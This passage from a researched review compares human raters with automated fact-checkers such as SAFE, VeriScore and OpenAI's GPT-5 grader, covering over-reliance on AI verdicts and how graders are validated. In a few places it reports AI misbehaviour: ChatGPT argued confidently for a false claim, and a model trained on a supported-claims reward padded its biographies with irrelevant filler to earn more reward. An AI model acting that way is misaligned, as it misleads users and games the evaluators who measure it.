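| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read. Showing them the passages as well did not significantly help, although they spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so had apparently read them. Many of those who caught a wrong explanation noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Current models contradict themselves less often, so raters today would have fewer such clues.

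Showing people an argument for each side reduced over-reliance but also removed much of the benefit of a correct explanation. ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. When arguing that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it stated this as fact, although he ranked fifth and it gave the correct rank when arguing the other side. Raters in Jain and colleagues' debate group had a similar problem, since they had to work out which of two fluent arguments was false.

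These groups are small, and the claims were harder than most sentences in a chatbot's answer. Si and colleagues also supplied the passages, so the 14-point improvement over seeing the claim alone shows the value of reading relevant evidence rather than searching for it. The retrieval system found everything needed to check a claim about 82% of the time, and accuracy was lower when it did not.

The two experiments nevertheless agree closely on when a verdict is worth showing. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. In Si and colleagues' experiment, an explanation beat the passages by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lost to them by 19 points when it was wrong. An explanation therefore gives better results on average only if

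8*q* > 19(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 70%. The same calculation for the DeepMind raters, with a gain of 6.7 points and a loss of about 19, gives 74%. The AI was right about only 60.5% of the sentences that went to people, so evidence alone should do better there, as it did.

On easier sentences, the AI's verdict would help raters more than evidence would, but the AI can check those sentences without raters. If the rates in the DeepMind experiment applied to all 1,918 sentences, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In a later round that covered the whole set, assisted raters were more accurate than unaided ones but no more accurate than the AI.

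An AI's verdict may mislead people less when the evidence is easy to open. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with two source documents that opened in the same window. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than clicked the chatbot's links in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and they used 36% of its wrong verdicts and 73% of its correct ones. Adding an explanation did not significantly change these rates, but fewer people opened every document when they had one (55% to 57%, compared with 83% without). Everyone saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it.

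### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, to find out how much this evidence improves the combined system. On the 280 doubtful sentences, these raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Combining their ratings with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3%, the paper's best result, which the researchers compare with the 89.3% from unaided raters.

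That comparison overstates the benefit of evidence. The 89.3% comes from first-round ratings, but the later test was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters may have had practice. The researchers acknowledge this as a possible reason for the later test's high score.

In a final round, the researchers had people from the same pool rate the full set again. This time they ran the groups with and without AI help simultaneously, which makes the comparison fairer. Unaided individual accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the doubtful sentences, it was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Practised raters without help were now almost as accurate as the individual raters who had seen evidence.

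The table compares the rounds. The two approximate figures follow from the totals beside them.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Majority right on those | Right on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rater itself | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| First round, unaided | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Later test with evidence, past raters admitted | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Final round, unaided | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Final round, with evidence | about 80% | 90.5% |

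In the final round, evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences, and the difference was not significant. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, were individually less accurate on the doubtful sentences than unaided raters (70.0% versus 74.1%, *p* = 0.004). Better raters lose more by deferring to a program that is right only 60.5% of the time. Evidence may still have contributed to the 91.3%, but that test also had more votes per sentence than the final round, which would raise a majority score by itself.

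The researchers attribute the improvement to practice. Some of the raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams at the company. But the paper compares averages for a changing group rather than tracking individuals from round to round. If raters who disliked the work or did it badly stopped signing up, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything. Memory of particular sentences is a less likely cause, because someone who rated 28 random sentences out of 1,918 in each of two rounds would see a repeat less than half the time.

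Raters may also have slowed down. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round (one every 2.4 minutes) and an average of 13 an hour in the final round (one every 4.6 minutes). Three of the four groups in the final-round average had AI help, which slows people down, so the figures don't show how much longer the unaided raters took. If they did take longer, some of their apparent skill may come from spending more time searching.

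Another project provides evidence that experience has a real effect. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), online workers judged statements about Covid-19, and agreement rose in a batch made up only of returning workers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which covers the same research, adds that the returning workers spent more time on each statement than newcomers. However, they judged the same statements as before and may have remembered some of them. People who choose to return may also be more diligent from the start.

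The kind of help that worked best for new raters had no measurable effect on experienced ones, and the AI's full output became harmful. Whatever caused this change between rounds, a developer who tests an assistant on newly recruited raters may misjudge how well it will help a team that has done the job for months.

### Later tests of routing

Routing has been less successful on other tasks and with newer models. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's answers. They chose their confidence cut-offs on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which avoids the main weakness of the DeepMind calculation. Combining people and AI gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to show whether this 0.4-point gain is real. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

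People also followed the AI's suggestions in this study. On the questions where the AI was least confident, some raters saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, not a significant improvement, when it was wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger project that Jain led, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room to improve accuracy by choosing between AI and human answers, but no reliable way to choose. Across 3,957 items from eight datasets, the AI was right 65.3% of the time and the human majority 62.5%, often on different items. A perfect method of choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even when they picked the best rule for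 choosing in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

The DeepMind result depended on the AI rater being less confident when it was likely to be wrong, and on people doing better than the AI on those sentences. The AI rater ran 50 separate web investigations to produce its confidence score, which may explain why the score worked so well. Shi and colleagues estimated confidence with methods that take less computation, such as asking the model to rate its own confidence or comparing five answers.

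Neither follow-up tested quotations without verdicts, so neither shows whether the benefit for new raters would recur. Shi and colleagues call it a promising starting point. They did test the opposite approach, showing raters up to three possible answers from the AI, each with a short rationale. On items the AI had got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the AI's answers. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the AI's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to it.

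The suggested answers lowered human accuracy most on FACTS Search, by 26.3 points. The model that produced them could not search the web, so it guessed from memory on questions that people would normally look up. The size of the loss is uncertain because the surviving records do not establish whether the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random, and the researchers don't know how many raters used the web. But the loss fits Kim and colleagues' finding that most people stopped searching for themselves after seeing a chatbot's answer.

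## Automated fact-checkers compared with human annotators

DeepMind's AI rater was more accurate on its own than the average person who checked the same sentences, and its verdicts sometimes made people less accurate. A developer might therefore replace human raters who search the web with a model that does the same. Three comparisons from 2024 and 2025 seem to support this, since the automated checker matched or beat people in each. But the human raters had limited time or sources in at least one comparison, and the checkers' developers usually decided which verdicts were correct.

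### SAFE and a score for long answers

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE used GPT-3.5, now obsolete, to split an answer into single claims and rewrite each so that it made sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. The model dropped claims that were irrelevant to the question, wrote Google queries for the rest, and judged whether the search results supported each claim. To test chatbots with SAFE, the researchers had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long answers and cover 38 topics.

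The share of claims that are supported, called precision, is a poor score by itself because a chatbot can reach 100% by making one safe claim. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with recall, which here means the number of supported claims relative to a target, K. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

precision P = S/T, recall R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

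K represents how many supported claims a reader wants, and claims beyond that number do not raise recall. The table shows three invented answers.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 20 of 25 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Long | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With K = 20, the medium answer scores higher than the short one even though it contains five unsupported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that different reasonable values of K changed the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. They also trained a model whose results show why recall is needed. It had the highest precision of six models on biographies (37%) because it wrote about one sentence per person, but its recall was 2%, compared with 47% for the untrained model.

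### What SAFE's human raters could read

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts on 16,011 claims with labels that people had given them for an earlier project. The Decoder reports that the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76, the human raters right in 19, and neither right in 5. If that sample is representative, SAFE's lead in accuracy was

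28% × (76% − 19%) = 16 percentage points.

This lead comes entirely from the claims on which SAFE and the raters disagreed, because on the others they were either both right or both wrong. SAFE's overall accuracy also depends on how many of their shared verdicts were right. It was 93% if all of them were, and lower otherwise.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) collected the human labels for *FActScore*, using biographies of 183 people written by three chatbots. Raters used only English Wikipedia to mark each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, whereas SAFE could use anything Google returned. The instructions required raters to mark a true claim "not supported" if Wikipedia left it out, and the comparison with SAFE could then count that label as a human error.

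This restriction probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. One of the three was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. About a quarter of all labels were "not supported", so if one in ten of those was wrong, the restriction would account for about 3 of the 28 points. A sample of 30 claims is too small for a reliable estimate.

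Some disagreements may have been about relevance. A chatbot wrongly said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, and also said that this is a TV show. Raters marked the second claim as irrelevant because it depended on the first, but an automated checker could reasonably have called it true.

The raters also had little time. Min and colleagues paid them $15 to $25 an hour and spent $4 per answer, which works out to 10 to 16 minutes. An average answer contained about 34 claims, so raters had roughly 17 to 28 seconds per claim.

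Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer comparison in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three raters with full internet access checked each of 786 claims from the same biography task, and SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5%. The claims and the labelling differed from the original comparison, so wider internet access may not explain the whole increase from 72%. Zhao and colleagues treated the majority verdict as correct, so SAFE could not have outscored it.

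Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, agreed with the raters on 89.3% of the claims. It reads a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if the page does not support the claim, whereas SAFE runs five searches by default. The researchers found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and that short search extracts could mislead it by leaving out context.

### The dispute over "superhuman" performance

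Wei and colleagues wrote that AI agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared the claim to calling chess software from 1985 superhuman. VentureBeat, which reported the dispute, agreed that SAFE needed a test against expert fact-checkers.

Marcus's description is unfair to the raters. Min and colleagues had recruited them from freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, and had screened them with a two-hour test. But he was right that the comparison did not justify the word "superhuman". SAFE outperformed people who had less than half a minute per claim and only one encyclopedia to consult, so the result does not show how it would compare with a professional who had the same sources as SAFE and enough time.

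Models have done less well at matching the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models struggled to predict the fact-checking site PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, though curated evidence helped. The task was harder than SAFE's because PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and neighbouring ratings can be difficult to tell apart.

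SAFE's cost advantage is clearer. The Decoder reports that SAFE costs $0.19 per answer and human annotators cost $4, about 21 times as much. Zhao and colleagues later found that SAFE cost $0.49 and took nearly 29 minutes per answer when it ran one step at a time, which lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. BAFE cost $0.07 and took 7 minutes. None of these figures includes paying people to check whether the automated verdicts are right.

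### Adding search to an AI judge

RLHF usually needs preference ratings rather than verdicts on single claims, so Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a version of SAFE into AI judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 LongFact questions, and the researchers changed one to three details, such as names or dates, in one answer from each pair. The unaltered answer was the gold label. In one pair, the altered answer gave nine as the number of storeys in the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and the other gave the correct number, eight.

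| Judge | Agreement with gold labels, no search | With the search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple instruction | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed instruction | 78% | 80% |

With the simple instruction, GPT-4o only had to pick the better answer. With the detailed one, taken from a judge called ArenaHard, it also had to write its own answer for comparison. Writing an answer probably made the model recall the relevant facts, whereas a judge that only has to pick an answer can choose based on style.

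The search tool helped the simple judge more mainly because that judge started much lower. With the tool, both judges followed the same steps, and Findeis and colleagues reused the same runs for both. The original judge decided only when the tool seemed unsuitable, for about 2% of the pairs, so the 81% and 80% come from almost the same system. The 18-point gain therefore reflects the weakness of the simple instruction as well as the value of search. Compared with the better-prepared judge, search fixed about two pairs in a hundred, too few to show a reliable benefit.

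Search might help more with obscure subjects. GPT-4o probably knows a good deal about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and a judge can see what to check when two nearly identical answers disagree about its storeys. Someone rating a single answer about a little-known person has neither advantage.

Three non-expert human raters agreed with the gold labels 77% of the time on average when they chose an answer, but 18% of their ratings were ties. If each tie counts as half right, their score falls to 72%. Both automated judges with the search tool did better. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may affect human raters. The experiment had only one group of human raters, so it can't show how much search would have improved their ratings.

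Access to a search engine alone did not noticeably help GPT-4o. The gain came from a procedure that made the model split each answer into claims and look them up. People have a similar problem, since many participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments could search but did not. When a user made a dangerous request, however, the procedure sometimes led the system to check the facts in both replies and choose the more accurate one, although the gold label favoured a refusal.

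### OpenAI's grader for GPT-5

For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a grader model with web access to extract claims from its chatbots' answers to typical ChatGPT prompts and mark minor and major errors. The chatbots could also search the web. Their results, from a chart by OpenAI, are below.

| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
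| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These models are no longer current. gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

The first column of percentages counts both minor and major errors, while the second counts only answers with a major error. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, so if its errors had been independent, about 29% of its answers would have contained at least one. 4.8% contained a major error, which suggests that most errors were minor or that several occurred in the same answers.

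To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". OpenAI does not report how often the grader was right in those disagreements, whereas DeepMind did report this for SAFE.

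### What 75% agreement can show

When the grader and the human raters disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least 25%. If the grader was right in three-quarters of the disagreements, about the same share as SAFE, it was still wrong on at least 6% of the claims, which is more than the 4.5% it marked as false for gpt-5-thinking.

If people reject few claims, a grader that accepts everything can have high agreement with them, just as it can have high overall accuracy. OpenAI's account of the check gives neither the number of claims nor the share that people rejected. The sample may have contained a larger share of rejected claims than ordinary answers do. If the grader had rejected only 10% of claims, people would have had to reject at least 15% to produce 25% disagreement. People would then have rejected more claims than the grader,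 which fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion that the grader found more errors.

The effect on the comparison between models depends on the kind of mistake the grader makes. If a model's true share of false claims is *e*, and the grader has a false acceptance rate *a* and a false alarm rate *f*, the measured share is

(1 − *a*)*e* + *f*(1 − *e*).

If the grader accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 3% of true ones, the measured rates of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3 correspond to true rates of about 2% and 12.6%, a larger improvement than OpenAI reported. If the grader instead rejects no true claims, but misses 60% of gpt-5-thinking's errors because they are subtler and only 20% of o3's, the true rates would be about 11% and 16%, and the improvement would be much smaller than reported.

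To distinguish between these cases, OpenAI would need to report the grader's false acceptances and false alarms separately for each model, not just a single agreement figure. The 75% agreement does show that the grader's verdicts often match people's, and the inspection is some evidence that people missed errors the grader caught.

OpenAI also tested the models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The grader, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer, used its browser to check them in batches of up to ten, and marked each true, false or unsure. It found more than five times as many factual errors in its own answers as in those of gpt-5-thinking, whether or not the models could search. OpenAI reports the 75% agreement only for the grader it used on ordinary ChatGPT prompts.

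### Errors that checkers and gold labels share

The o3 test showed no sign that the grader favoured its own answers, but a grader can still share a misconception with the model it is checking or be misled by the same web page.

A coding test by Findeis and colleagues gives clearer evidence of the risk in using a judge related to the model being judged. AI judges, most of them GPT-4 models, chose between correct programs and incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, they picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, less often than chance. The researchers suggest that the judges may have preferred text like their own, although the correct programs also differed in style. Running the code raised one judge's score from 38% to 72%. Searching the web is a weaker check than running code because a web page may be wrong.

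Reviewing only the disagreements, as DeepMind and OpenAI did, also misses errors that the checker and the annotators share. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the cases in which their checker disagreed with the gold labels of existing test sets. This raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains chatbot answers. Part of this increase is real, because some of the gold labels were wrong. But such a review can only raise the checker's score, since it leaves out claims that the checker and the gold label both got wrong.

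Verdicts also change with the source of evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies written by small models against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Some of the remaining claims were probably true details missing from Wikipedia, and some may have been errors repeated on other websites, but the scores do not separate the two.

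### How researchers validated graders in 2026

Some reports published in 2026 include detailed audits of their automated graders, while others include no validation. The hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 system card, published in July, does not report how often its grader agreed with people. OpenAI tested the model on conversations that users had flagged, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra. The test therefore covers problems that users complained about, but it does not show whether the grader judges the new answers correctly.

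Some papers compare how often an automated fact-checker agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and the model gpt-5-nano labelled 200 claims from FActScore. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The authors conclude that the model performs on par with a human rater. But matching the students is a low standard, because they disagreed on 27% of the claims and so their average error rate must have been at least 13.5%.

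Amatya and colleagues give more useful figures for VeriScore, a checker similar to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Together with its overall agreement of 84%, these figures imply that it accepted about 6% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 20% of the supported ones.

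A false alarm rate of 20% would make a strong model look much less accurate than it is. If only 5% of the model's claims were false, the checker would report an error rate of about 24%. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for well-known subjects, because a checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one when it finds no evidence for it, and evidence is easier to find on those subjects.

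The audit also found problems with the extraction of claims, before any were checked. Both researchers thought that 24 of the 300 extracted claims were not claims, and two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FastFact-Bench, a test set that can measure extraction separately. It contains 400 answers, averaging 465 words, with human labels for both the extraction of claims and the verdicts on them.

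A score can be misleading even when every claim is judged correctly. VeriScore credits true claims that do not answer the question, and removing these lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for models that wrote long answers. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a reward based mainly on supported claims, 36% of its biographies contained such filler, and answers with more filler earned higher rewards. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that separate yes-or-no checks can't express whether an answer puts facts in the right order or covers the subject properly. It proposes structured grading guides instead, partly to avoid depending on noisy web search.

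### Experts as auditors of AI verdicts

Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, with 143 hidden test claims mixed in. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, because 120 were false. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been false claims they accepted, because only 23 test claims were true.

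The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three increasingly capable AI checkers, one per round, and changed a label only if the AI's case was stronger. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. The researchers' breakdown of these decisions implies that when the specialists had been wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its verdict on 32 of 40 claims. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its verdict on only 4 of 23.

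These experts were much less prone to over-reliance than DeepMind's raters, perhaps because they knew the subject and had reached their own verdict first. However, they reviewed the same claims in every round, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them more than once.

The resulting labels became a test set. SAFE scored 55.9% on it, even when running on the newer GPT-4.1. It marked only 41% of the supported claims as supported, because its short search extracts seldom contain the evidence for a complex scientific statement. Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and scored 83.4% with the same model. That comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because experts had used its verdicts to revise the labels. The researchers acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a test set to a checker's style of reasoning, and they plan to have experts recheck the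 test set periodically.

Building the test set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the portion used for testing, the first round of unaided checking took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three rounds of auditing took the rest. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, or about $63 for the report, but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.
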